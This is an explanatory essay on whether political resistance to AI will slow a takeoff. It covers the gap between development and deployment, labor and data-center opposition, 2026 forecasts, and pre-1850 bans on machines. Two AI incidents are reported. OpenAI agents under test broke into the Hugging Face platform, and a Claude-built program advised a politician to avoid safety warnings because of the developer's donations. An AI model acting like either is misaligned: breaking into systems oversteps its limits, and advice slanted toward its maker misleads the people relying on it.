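# Will political resistance slow AI enough to change its takeoff?

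## What a takeoff is and where politics could slow it

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at most intellectual work to far beyond it. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine better than any person at such work could therefore design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start from Good's argument and ask which parts of the AI industry could drive their own improvement in this way, and how quickly.

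AI provokes political resistance because it is a labor-saving technology, meaning one that produces the same output with fewer or less skilled workers. Such technologies draw opposition from incumbents, the workers, professions and firms whose income depends on the existing way of doing things. But incumbents mostly fight the use of a technology, and a takeoff would happen largely inside the companies that build AI. It is far from obvious that keeping AI out of a hospital or a law firm would slow development at those companies.

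### Building AI and using it

Development is the research, training and testing that produce more capable AI models. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months, and later refinements take much less time. Deployment is the use of AI by people and organizations outside the company that built it. On November 9, 2026, for example, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in those fields must apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

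Deployment only begins when a model is released. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan splits the path of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. A reviewer in the online law journal Jotwell gives a legal example: a new language model is invention, a legal research tool built on it is innovation, and mass adoption of the tool by law firms is diffusion. A bar association could delay that adoption for years while the model's maker trained several successors.

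Companies also use their own models, released or not, for their own work, including AI research. This is called internal deployment, and it usually comes before public release. Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). The head start can be a large advantage. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, said that during the months when only OpenAI had its Astra model, productivity rose so much that the company moved some of its plans forward by six months (quoted in Liberty 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*).

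Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run models, measured in chips, arithmetic operations, or gigawatts of electrical power. What a given stock of chips can achieve also depends on the software, so researchers often multiply compute by software efficiency to get "effective compute". In Open Philanthropy's illustration, one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A county that refuses a data center reduces the number of chips but doesn't make the software less efficient.

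That other factor drives the software feedback loop, in which AI improves the methods for building AI, so that progress can speed up without more chips. Davidson and colleagues' central example is a leading company that has automated all of its research and engineering. Its AI systems improve the training algorithms, which yield better AI systems, which improve the algorithms further. If doubling the research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software, each doubling arrives sooner than the one before it. If it yields less than that, progress slows again after an initial jump. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate of 1.2 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes both outcomes, and they give about even odds that software alone would sustain acceleration. Those odds set aside regulation and other human obstacles,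 and so leave out political resistance.

AI could also speed up the design of chips and, with robots, the building of chip factories. These feedback loops are slower because a new chip design takes many months to reach large numbers of machines, and a new factory takes years to build.

### What AI can do in December 2026

The strongest models now do work that until recently took specialists weeks or was beyond them. Anthropic reports that during testing before release, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations that were otherwise infeasible, produced original, working designs for three electronic devices, settled two open questions in black-hole physics, and in 30 hours rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, observed that models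 could hardly produce one coherent line of code four years earlier and now wrote most of the code at the big AI companies. OpenAI says its AI can now take on a well-defined research task that would occupy a skilled researcher for a few days. Liberty reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own) for every human workday. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the independent evaluator METR, found that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace.

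### Four things a delay could change

"Slowing the takeoff" can mean several things. Takeoff dynamics here means when the takeoff starts, how fast it runs, how many developers are near the front, and how far their unreleased models are ahead of public ones. Political resistance could change any one of these without changing the others.

The start of a takeoff and its speed are the easiest to confuse. The forecasting group AI Futures (2025) uses a model with a series of milestones: an "automated coder" that can replace a company's whole coding staff, then an AI researcher as good as the best human one, then superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. The group forecasts the date of the automated coder separately from the time between it and superintelligence. A year ago, one of its forecasters gave a 30% chance that this interval would be less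 than a year and a 60% chance that it would be less than three. In the model's fastest simulations, AI gets better at choosing which experiments are worth doing, and that improvement alone keeps progress accelerating. In others, the acceleration dies out, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until more compute is available. A shortage of data centers would therefore lengthen some takeoffs a great deal and others hardly at all.

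Suppose a takeoff would begin in January 2030 and last twelve months. Local opposition holds up the data centers that a company needs to get its first fully automated research team running, and the start slips to July 2031. If the software feedback loop then runs on chips already in place, the takeoff still lasts twelve months. The world has gained eighteen months to prepare, but no extra time to react once the takeoff starts. It could even have less time to react, because delay can build up an overhang, an unused stock of chips, methods or unreleased capability that allows a sudden jump once the restraint ends.

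A waiting period, by contrast, would lengthen a takeoff but barely delay its start. Amodei has proposed that a company should have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026) describes and amends the idea in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. If a takeoff ran through five successive models, four such waits would add at most eight to twelve months, and probably less, since the company could keep working with its older models in the meantime.

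An observer could count the developers near the front by picking a cutoff, say six months behind the best model, and counting the companies within it. Davidson and colleagues expect that a takeoff in software alone would most likely begin in the United States and would concentrate power among those who own the chips and algorithms. A takeoff that also needed better chips would involve firms from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Regulation can also reduce the number of developers, because a large company can absorb compliance costs that a small one can't. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) covers related complaints from smaller labs about US government rules for evaluating new models, which the labs could not read.

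The gap between unreleased and public models is harder to see from outside. Anthropic first gave a Mythos-class model to only a handful of organizations, then released a public version less than three months later (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). In *If it's not safe for the public*, the software writer Jacob Brinton used a METR chart to compare Anthropic's internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models led by an average of about 5 points on the chart's capability index. Seven months at one company is thin evidence for a trend. Patel gives a separate reason to expect a wider gap. If progress doubles in pace, a three-month lead contains what used to be six months of progress. Safety worries could also widen the gap. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026)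 reports that staff at both companies fear some models are too unsafe to release at all. Such models could still do research inside the companies.

### Three links between resistance and risk

For political resistance to alter the danger from AI, three things have to be true:

1. Resistance slows deployment, or slows the construction of data centers and their power supply.
2. Slower deployment or construction slows development.
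3. Slower development changes catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control, or seizure of power with the help of AI.

If any of the three conditions fails, political resistance doesn't change the risk, at least by this route. A union that keeps AI out of every port in the country meets the first condition but may do nothing to meet the other two.

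Blocking construction slows development fairly directly, because chips need somewhere to run. Restricting use slows it by reducing the revenue available for compute, a link Todd (2026) describes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies (leaving out Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in 2026 up to the time he wrote. When revenue grows that fast, losing some of it delays development only briefly. At 8-fold a year, a company that loses a tenth of its sales to restrictions returns to its earlier revenue in under three weeks, and one that loses half does so in four months. Restrictions would have more effect if they lowered the growth rate itself, since the loss would then compound, or if growth were already slowing for other reasons.

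Patel suggests that resistance could lead companies to keep their best models internal. If each new release puts another group of workers out of a job, companies may decide that releases provoke the public and the government while internal research doesn't. Resistance would then slow the use of AI, but development might continue at the same speed, and the gap between unreleased and public models would widen.

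Slower development also does not automatically lower the risk. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Together, these claims imply that extra time is valuable if developers and governments use it to work on safeguards. Extra time could make matters worse if it only lets a less careful developer catch up.

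### Who resists, and what they can act on

| What they act on | Who tends to act | Usual means | What slows first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use at work | Workers, professions, established firms | Strikes and contracts, licensing rules, lawsuits, lobbying | Deployment |
| Construction | Residents near data centers, local and state officials | Permits, zoning, power connections, moratoriums | Growth of compute |
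| Training of the most capable models | National officials and legislatures | Mandatory testing, licenses, waiting periods | Development |

Dockworkers are the standard American example of workers resisting automation. In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, the policy writer Anton Leicht recalls that automating US ports seemed possible for about two months, until the longshoremen's union blocked it. He expects many more "AI longshoremen", mostly office workers who are richer, more numerous, and spread across the country instead of clustered in a few harbors. Professions such as law and medicine can also use licensing rules, which already decide who may do the work, while most office workers have no such rules. Established firms may resist an AI product that undercuts them, though many of the same firms will be buying AI to cut their own costs.

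Residents near a proposed data center can oppose it over noise or their electricity bills even if they have no view on AI. A local government can respond with a moratorium, a temporary official halt to permits, construction or use. Fear can also lead people with no direct stake to join the opposition. Leicht compares this to nuclear power, whose growth in the United States stalled after the accident at Three Mile Island despite the government's strong interest in the technology.

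Officials have already acted on the models themselves. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. That order restricted who could use the models, while rules on what developers do internally are newer and mostly milder. Maheshwari and colleagues list California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, all of which make developers plan for the risks of internal deployment and report on them. In August 2026 Fortune interpreted the US government's evaluation framework to mean that a company's own staff might be limited in using a new model while officials examine it. Amodei's legislative proposals, reviewed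 in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Patel would bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the public had been using that model for at least 90 days, which would affect both the speed of a takeoff and the gap.

So the people with the strongest motive to resist AI are mostly not those best able to slow its development. Accountants whose jobs are threatened can influence how AI is used in accounting, but that is several steps away from a training run. National officials can influence the training run itself, but many of them want their country to have the best AI first. The same CFR article reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations.

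## Three forecasts of what political resistance will do

Forecasters who expect political resistance to AI disagree about what it will achieve. Some expect it to slow AI broadly, much as opposition slowed nuclear power. Others expect governments, companies and ordinary users to go ahead with AI despite it. A third group expects it to keep AI out of many workplaces while the takeoff happens inside AI companies. These groups overlap, and Leicht has made arguments that support all three forecasts.

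### Resistance will slow AI broadly

Leicht cites the fight over port automation because dockworkers won it against the same pressures that people expect to overcome opposition to AI. The economy stood to gain, rival countries had already automated their ports, and an automated port could run without the workers who opposed it. Leicht sees no reason to expect those pressures to be more effective against office workers.

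Current AI does best at coding, formulaic analysis and language tasks, so it first threatens white-collar workers, many of them young professionals who haven't yet built up the more unusual skills that might keep them in demand. They are richer, more numerous and much more visible to the public than dockworkers. In ChinaTalk's August 2026 interview *How AI becomes a political crisis*, Leicht said this visibility matters because voters have limited sympathy for a steelworker who loses his job at 55, but a great many of them have children who hope for an office career. Voters could be alarmed without mass unemployment. If a few companies went under and blamed AI, the story would be that AI had wiped out 20,000 jobs.

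The political reaction to AI does seem to be coming before large job losses. According to The Insider, AI has so far caused no meaningful rise in unemployment in the United States or Europe, yet anxiety about growing inequality helped shape the 2026 US midterm elections. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire reports that 26 percent of US voters feel positive about AI and 46 percent negative, and he expects AI policy to be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes a backlash that crosses party lines, with the left-wing senator and the former Trump strategist on the same side.

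A disaster could turn opinion against AI faster, as Three Mile Island did with nuclear power. Leicht adds that the Soviet Union also grew wary of nuclear power after Chernobyl. AI hasn't had an equivalent yet. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts at least one episode a year since 2023 in which safety fears take over the public debate. Two events set off the episode in September 2026. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI agents under test had broken into a platform for sharing AI models. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon also resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That month, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) described House Democrats who wanted to delay the congressional recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards.

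By August, Leicht had come to doubt that safety would become a big political issue, because an accident frightening enough to move voters might already be a catastrophe. The US government did act in 2026, in response to a capability rather than an accident. Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding security holes that worried banks went to the Treasury. According to the ChinaTalk interview, the administration then intervened heavily, despite its public commitment to leave AI alone.

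*Protectionism will Slow the Deployment of AI*, posted on the online forum LessWrong soon after ChatGPT appeared, made a related argument about class. It argued that governments are bad at long-term strategy but respond readily to lawyers, doctors, academics, journalists and managers, because most legislators, civil servants and donors belong to the same professional class. These professionals had read for years about machines replacing truck drivers, and ChatGPT let them try at home a technology that could replace them too.

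According to the post, they could ask for bans on AI in certain professions, more occupational licensing, rules to protect children, legal liability for model makers, and a license requirement for developing AI at all. Politicians could defend such measures without mentioning jobs. The post predicts that the rules will be badly designed for safety but will slow AI research as well as use.

A commenter objected that greatly slowing AI in the United States would take a new federal law, which the technology industry could block by winning over any one of the House, the Senate, the president, the courts or the bureaucracy. The author replied that agencies can stretch their existing powers, as one did when it banned evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. That ban ran for most of a year before the Supreme Court ended it in August 2021, and AI can change a lot in that time.

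*Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) likewise argues that the government could use existing laws instead of waiting for new ones. For example, the Commerce Department acted quickly in June 2026 when it ordered restrictions on two Anthropic models. But agencies answer to the president, and *Republicans Are Paralyzed on AI, Met With Boos, and Slipping in Polls* (Rubin, 2026) reports that Donald Trump rejects any suggestion of regulating AI. Under such a president, an agency is more likely to step in over national security than over accountants' jobs.

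A harder problem for this forecast is that clients can get around professional protections. Leicht told ChinaTalk that he expects lawyers, accountants and others to win laws that keep a human in the loop, but that he expects those laws to fail eventually. A firm that runs almost entirely on AI will offer something just short of legal advice at a much lower price. The profession can lobby to ban that firm, but clients can then ask an ordinary chatbot or run an open-source model. To make the law effective, a government would have to stop every model from discussing a contract or processing a spreadsheet.

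Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Leicht, answered that a strong lobby would target the product itself instead of settling for a required human signature. Leicht agreed that the lobby would have to try, and he thinks cautious clients would stay with traditional firms anyway. The forecast of a broad slowdown is therefore more reliable for the next few years than for the long run.

### Institutions set the pace

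Others expect a slow transformation even if nobody fights it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, because each stage from invention to diffusion has its own speed limit. A hospital that wants an AI tool still has to test it, fit it into its procedures and retrain its staff.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the core of their argument, that AI brings benefits and causes harm when people deploy it, and that a long causal chain separates a new capability from its effects on society. Companies, professions and regulators can intervene at many points along that chain, so they worry less about how fast capabilities improve. They apply this even to AI that improves itself, because many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the system,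 where better technical design can't remove them.

The two returned to the subject in November 2026 with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announced a research organization called STABL. STABL will study both the pace of AI progress and the obstacles between AI and its effects. The three call AI transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will matter more. Their main example is medicine, where clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks, even if AI found new drugs much faster.

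They don't want to preserve all of these obstacles. They think people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed are good at finding bottlenecks but don't go on to ask whether drug testing could safely go faster. They criticize bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. They write that slowing change can provide valuable time, but that preserving the status quo shouldn't become a goal in itself.

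A chart by the Carnegie Endowment groups Narayanan and Kapoor with the economist Daron Acemoglu as "the patient". People in this camp think AI will take more than ten years to complete many work tasks reliably, partly because of friction inside organizations. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market in 2035. But she objects that effects that start gradually needn't stay gradual, so a slow start doesn't put AI in the same class as earlier technologies.

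The Hugging Face incident is a more specific problem for the claim that harm comes from deployment, because OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, with no customer involved. Counting a company's own use and testing as deployment would save the claim but make it much less reassuring, since no hospital, court or licensing board stands between an internally used model and its effects. The better defense is to doubt that AI can yet drive its own development. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones, and they report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced for them.

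### Resistance will fail

Anyone who expects resistance to fail has to explain why it so often succeeds. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson showed how a small group can beat a large one. Suppose a machine would cost 10,000 workers $50,000 a year each and save 100 million customers $10 a year each. The customers gain $1 billion in total, twice what the workers lose. But no customer will go to a meeting over $10, and each can leave the lobbying to the others. A worker who stands to lose $50,000 will pay dues, strike and vote on that issue alone.

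The people who lose from AI may be scattered. In a study of the jobs debate, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Those workers would range from trainee accountants to junior programmers and would share no union, town or employer. News Times' *AI job loss scare looms over American politics* (2026) contrasts AI job losses with the factory closures that hit the industrial Midwest, and adds that unions represent only a fraction of the white-collar workers at risk. The stake on the other side is concentrated in a handful of AI companies, and technology firms are already major political donors.

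The gains to ordinary people could also be far larger than $10. A commenter on *Protectionism will Slow the Deployment of AI* objected to the post on these grounds. The commenter argued that lawyers could defeat an invention that hurts only lawyers, but no coalition would form to stop AI if it made nearly everyone much better off, including many whose jobs it threatens.

Olson's logic is inconclusive here. AI may threaten almost every office job eventually, but if it reaches occupations one at a time, a dispute over AI-written tax returns still sets an organized profession against customers who each save a little money. Elections also differ from lobbying because voting takes almost no effort, so a scattered group can win if enough of its members care.

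Rivalry between states gives governments a reason to oppose efforts to slow AI. Sinha reports that Trump said at the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins." In the ChinaTalk interview, Leicht described frontier AI as one of the few things the United States does much better than China. A pause that covered only frontier development would give up that advantage while China kept building its own chip industry, and a treaty to prevent this would require inspectors to verify industrial policy inside China. McGuire considers both today's near-absence of federal regulation and a drastic pause politically unsustainable.

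Many politicians want AI to spread faster, too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called adoption "surprisingly slow", and The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026) asks why so many political leaders share his impatience. The stock market may be part of the reason. Leicht doubts that any government would knowingly crash it by shutting down AI development.

Money influences both parties. Rubin, in an opinion column, calls the Republicans captive to Silicon Valley donors. Mesa (2026), in *Democrats' AI Dilemma*, describes a case involving the Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November after appealing to skepticism about AI. A staffer for their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had built a program, largely with Anthropic's Claude, that read lawmakers' posts and drafted lines for Jeffries. After Coxon's resignation, the program's output recommended "hearings/oversight"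 instead of a bill, and recommended that Jeffries avoid repeating Coxon's warnings because of Anthropic's donations to Democrats. Jeffries' office said he didn't know about the program and never used its material.

That denial makes the episode weak evidence about money, but it is still good evidence about how AI spreads. One employee brought it into a politician's office, and the office says the politician didn't know. Customers can also start using AI on their own. In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Leicht gives the example of people who generate an image themselves instead of hiring a graphic designer, which a rule for design firms wouldn't prevent. He thinks AI spreads less easily this way when serious money or health is at stake, because people then want an institution they trust.

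A severe shock to office employment would test these forecasts. Leicht told ChinaTalk that a pause on deployment "definitely follows" from 10 percent unemployment. Those who expect resistance to fail can reply that politicians would still need a workable policy. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht finds that existing ideas for dealing with AI-driven job losses are either technically flawed or politically unviable. But a government with no good plan might pass a bad one, such as a crude ban on AI agents, which is easy to draft.

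Competition with China is a good reason to build powerful models, but a much weaker reason to let them do work such as preparing Americans' taxes. The LessWrong post predicted that Washington could keep funding military research while large technology companies tacitly agreed not to deploy AI that would replace lawyers.

### Deployment will slow and the takeoff will not

Such a bargain would fit the third forecast. People who hold it accept much of what Leicht says about lawyers and accountants. They expect rules to slow AI's spread through the economy, perhaps for years, but to have little effect on when AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe. Most of the economy might still run on human labor at that point, even if existing models could in theory do much of the work. They agree that a strict limit on chips or training would delay the danger, but think it would be much harder to pass than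 a rule that protects jobs.

The best-known scenario of such a takeoff is *AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. When the scenario opens in mid-2025, personal assistants that can order dinner struggle to find users, while coding and research agents are starting to transform their professions out of public view. As Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) summarize in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the scenario's AI then goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. In Leicht's description of the scenario's politics, by the time a cheap remote AI worker appears, the US president has become so committed to AI that he ignores pleas to regulate it.

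The forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. At publication, the authors' most likely year for human-level AI was 2027, and their median forecasts were somewhat later. Around the start of 2026, they moved their forecasts for autonomous coding to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034, as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Simply slowing the scenario to the 65 percent pace would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029.

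Timelines then shortened again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), after adding two new measures, the speed-up AI gives programmers and AI companies' revenue. If political resistance cut sales, the revenue measure would make progress inside the companies look slower than it was.

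The largest change came on November 10, in response to METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, which METR attributed mostly to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The group can't date these milestones precisely, since its forecasts can shift by years within one year. Its view of where the takeoff happens has changed less.

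These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though Lifland and colleagues want one, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They expect things to continue as they are unless someone acts on frontier development itself, and most resistance over jobs isn't aimed at that.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes several dates that people often confuse, including when someone develops a given AI system, when AI affects the physical world, and when humans can no longer change the outcome. A licensing rule for accountants, for example, would delay some of the physical effects but barely change the other two dates. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and calls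 for a pause.

Leicht can sound like a member of this camp. In the ChinaTalk interview, he said voters who worry about jobs don't strongly object to AI that stays inside the company that made it. If a government stopped the rollout, development could continue internally, much as Patel suggests. Leicht also thinks hasty safety rules could have the same effect, since they mostly govern models that outsiders can use.

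But Leicht has also made the best case against a takeoff behind closed doors. In April 2025, Leicht argued that AI progress might be "homeostatic", meaning that it tends to slow itself as it speeds up. Rapid deployment strains the developer, because a very popular product requires marketers, lawyers and administrators, and the company's research culture suffers. It also takes compute away from research, because chips take years to order and install, and a company that suddenly has more customers must serve them with the chips it has. Sudden change also provokes a backlash. Leicht compares the violent reaction to the fast automation of weaving with the milder reaction to the slower automation of farming.

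Leicht argues that investors won't let AI companies avoid these constraints by keeping their models to themselves. The companies will soon need to raise sums equal to sizable parts of large countries' GDP, he says, and to do that they will have to prove what AI can do by deploying it at scale. He doesn't think secret cyberwarfare programs would be enough proof.

Two of Leicht's brakes can speed up AI development instead. Rules that keep customers away let a company use more of its chips for research, at least until the lost revenue hurts. With a smaller customer business, the company would also be more like the research laboratory it used to be.

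The investor argument is stronger, but losing investors would take time to slow AI. Leicht himself points out that companies largely settle how much compute they will have about two years in advance. If a takeoff begins next year, it will run mostly on chips that companies have already ordered, and investors who lose faith during 2027 will be too late to stop it. If it begins in 2032, investors will have years to withdraw, and the same political backlash could be decisive.

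Leicht conceded in 2025 that readers who believe in an intelligence explosion driven by software might not find his model persuasive. He doubted such an explosion partly because many companies had good engineers but few had made major advances, which suggested that engineering labor wasn't the main constraint. METR's estimate weakens that doubt, since AI now seems to be speeding up at least one leading developer. It is still unclear whether this will continue without more chips.

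### Four questions that divide the forecasts

Much of the disagreement comes down to matters of fact.

1. How long did past delays last? Carl Benedikt Frey's history of technology includes rulers who banned machines outright, and dockworkers and nuclear regulators have held machines back more recently. If such delays usually lasted decades, a broad slowdown is plausible. If they usually lasted a few years, Leicht is right that professional protections won't hold. But "a few years" is long enough to matter if the takeoff comes in 2027, provided that the delay reaches development at all.

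2. Do today's limits bind? A law can forbid AI legal advice while clients get it from a chatbot every evening. Good evidence is scarce, because the best data on how people use AI, and on whether it assists workers or replaces them, belongs to the AI companies. Leicht told ChinaTalk that Anthropic publishes useful figures, but they cover only one company's customers, who may not be typical. Limits on construction are easier to observe, since a data center can't be built in secret.

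3. Will national governments join in? States, towns and professions can restrict use, but only national governments are in a good position to restrict the most capable models throughout a country. In September, the Associated Press' *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (2026) described a president and a field of would-be successors pulling in opposite directions. Leicht expects the real opportunity for legislation in 2027, once politicians have studied the midterm results. McGuire looks to the 2028 election. If Lifland and colleagues are right about the superhuman AI researcher, voters in 2028 will be choosing a president after it has arrived.

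4. How much does development depend on deployment? Companies may need customers to pay for the next generation of chips, and they may learn things from those customers that they couldn't learn alone. If so, resistance to use also slows research. If AI can improve itself on the chips already in place, resistance to use mostly widens the gap between what companies have and what the public sees. One telling observation would be what an AI company does with its chips after a new rule takes away some of its customers. It could cancel its next order, or it could give the spare chips to its researchers.

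## Machines that were banned or broken before 1850

How long earlier generations held machines back depends partly on which of the old stories are true. In a well-known account, told in his book *The Technology Trap* and summarized in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past*, the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues that for most of history, rulers feared unrest more than they valued extra output. They tended to side with craftsmen against machines because craftsmen who lost their work might riot and threaten the government. Frey cites the Roman emperor Vespasian, who refused to use machines to move columns because he worried about unemployment, and King Sigismund of Poland, who told craftsmen in 1523 not to devise anything new. By Frey's account, British governments were the first to side with inventors, which may be why Britain industrialized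 first.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr agrees that the British state's choice mattered but also stresses competition between states. In a column for VoxEU, he points out that nobody ever united Europe as the Mongols and the Ming united China. European rulers competed for the best artisans and thinkers, who could leave a country that suppressed their ideas. Mokyr adds that rivalry alone wasn't enough, since India and the Middle East were also divided for much of their history and saw no comparable growth.

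Early resistance can look more powerful than it was. Mokyr (2020), in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation*, cautions that innovation before 1750 was too weak to cause major disruption. If so, few machines in that period threatened enough jobs to be worth banning. Some of the famous bans were also evaded, and one reported ban never happened.

### What guilds could do

A craft guild was an association of people in the same trade, usually in a single town. Many began more like social clubs. Desmet, Greif and Parente (2018), in *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions*, report that of 639 early English guilds with known rules, only 110 regulated their members' economic activity. Guilds later turned against labor-saving machines when these threatened their members' jobs, but they generally accepted inventions that saved capital or required more skill.

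Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, describes how guilds could keep a machine out without banning it by name. They fixed prices, so an inventor couldn't undersell his competitors, and procedures, so he couldn't change how he made the product. Guilds also controlled who could enter the trade, and newcomers spent years as apprentices learning the old methods before they could work on their own.

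Guilds could also call on the town government. The ribbon loom, which let one weaver make several ribbons at once, was a frequent target. Frey and Rahbari write in *Automation and its enemies* that many European cities banned automatic looms in the 17th century because they feared unrest. How well those bans worked is much less clear. The loom was banned in Cologne, a center of silk-ribbon weaving, in 1685 and again in 1719, which suggests that the first ban had not kept it out.

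Leiden's guilds asked for a ban on the ribbon loom in 1604 and didn't get one. According to Desmet and colleagues, the city government worried that the industry would move to nearby Delft, where guilds were weaker.

The printing press shows how a new trade can become an incumbent. Scribes' guilds resisted printing in the 1460s but soon lost. Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, attributes their defeat to the vast benefits of printing and to the other work scribes could find as clerks. The printers then formed guilds that protected their own methods far more successfully. As late as 1772, Basel's master printers took legal action to stop Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier metal press.

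### The gig mill and the stocking frame

The gig mill, a machine for finishing woolen cloth, threatened some of the best-paid workers in the English wool industry. A law of 1551 prohibited it. Mokyr calls this a classic case of successful resistance and writes that the authorities enforced the law until the last decades of the 18th century, which would mean workers kept the machine out for more than two centuries. Parliament repealed the law in 1809, after heavy lobbying by both sides.

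But the gig mill never disappeared. Mokyr finds traces of it in the 17th century under the name "mozing mill". Desmet and colleagues, drawing on the historian Adrian Randall, report that shearers in Gloucester were already using it on fine cloth before mill owners there extended it to rough cloth in 1794. Elsewhere in the West of England, shearers held off widespread use for nearly two decades with lawsuits, strikes and violence. Those in Wiltshire and Somerset gave up when Gloucester's cheaper mills took their business. So the law probably limited the machine's use for a very long time without ending it, but the best-documented delay lasted less than twenty years. Resistance may also have hurt the industry, which Mokyr writes declined where resistance was well organized, as in the western counties.

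The story of William Lee's stocking frame is partly legend. In the popular version, Lee invented a knitting machine in 1589 and showed it to Queen Elizabeth I, who refused him a patent because it would take away the living of poor hand knitters. Nottinghamshire County Council's *Inventions from Nottingham* says that little concrete is known about Lee. By contrast, an old account quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Story of William Lee and His Knitting Machine* (2019) reports, as hearsay, that the queen was disappointed because the frame made woolen stockings instead of the silk ones she liked to wear.

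Lee had asked the queen for money or a monopoly. She refused both, but she didn't ban his machine. According to the Science Museum Group's *William Lee*, he still got no patent after building a version that made fine silk stockings. He moved to France in 1603 and died there in poverty in 1610. His machines were soon common in London and Nottinghamshire, and their design barely changed until 1758. The queen's refusal hurt Lee, but it probably delayed the machine by a few decades at most.

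### The Luddites

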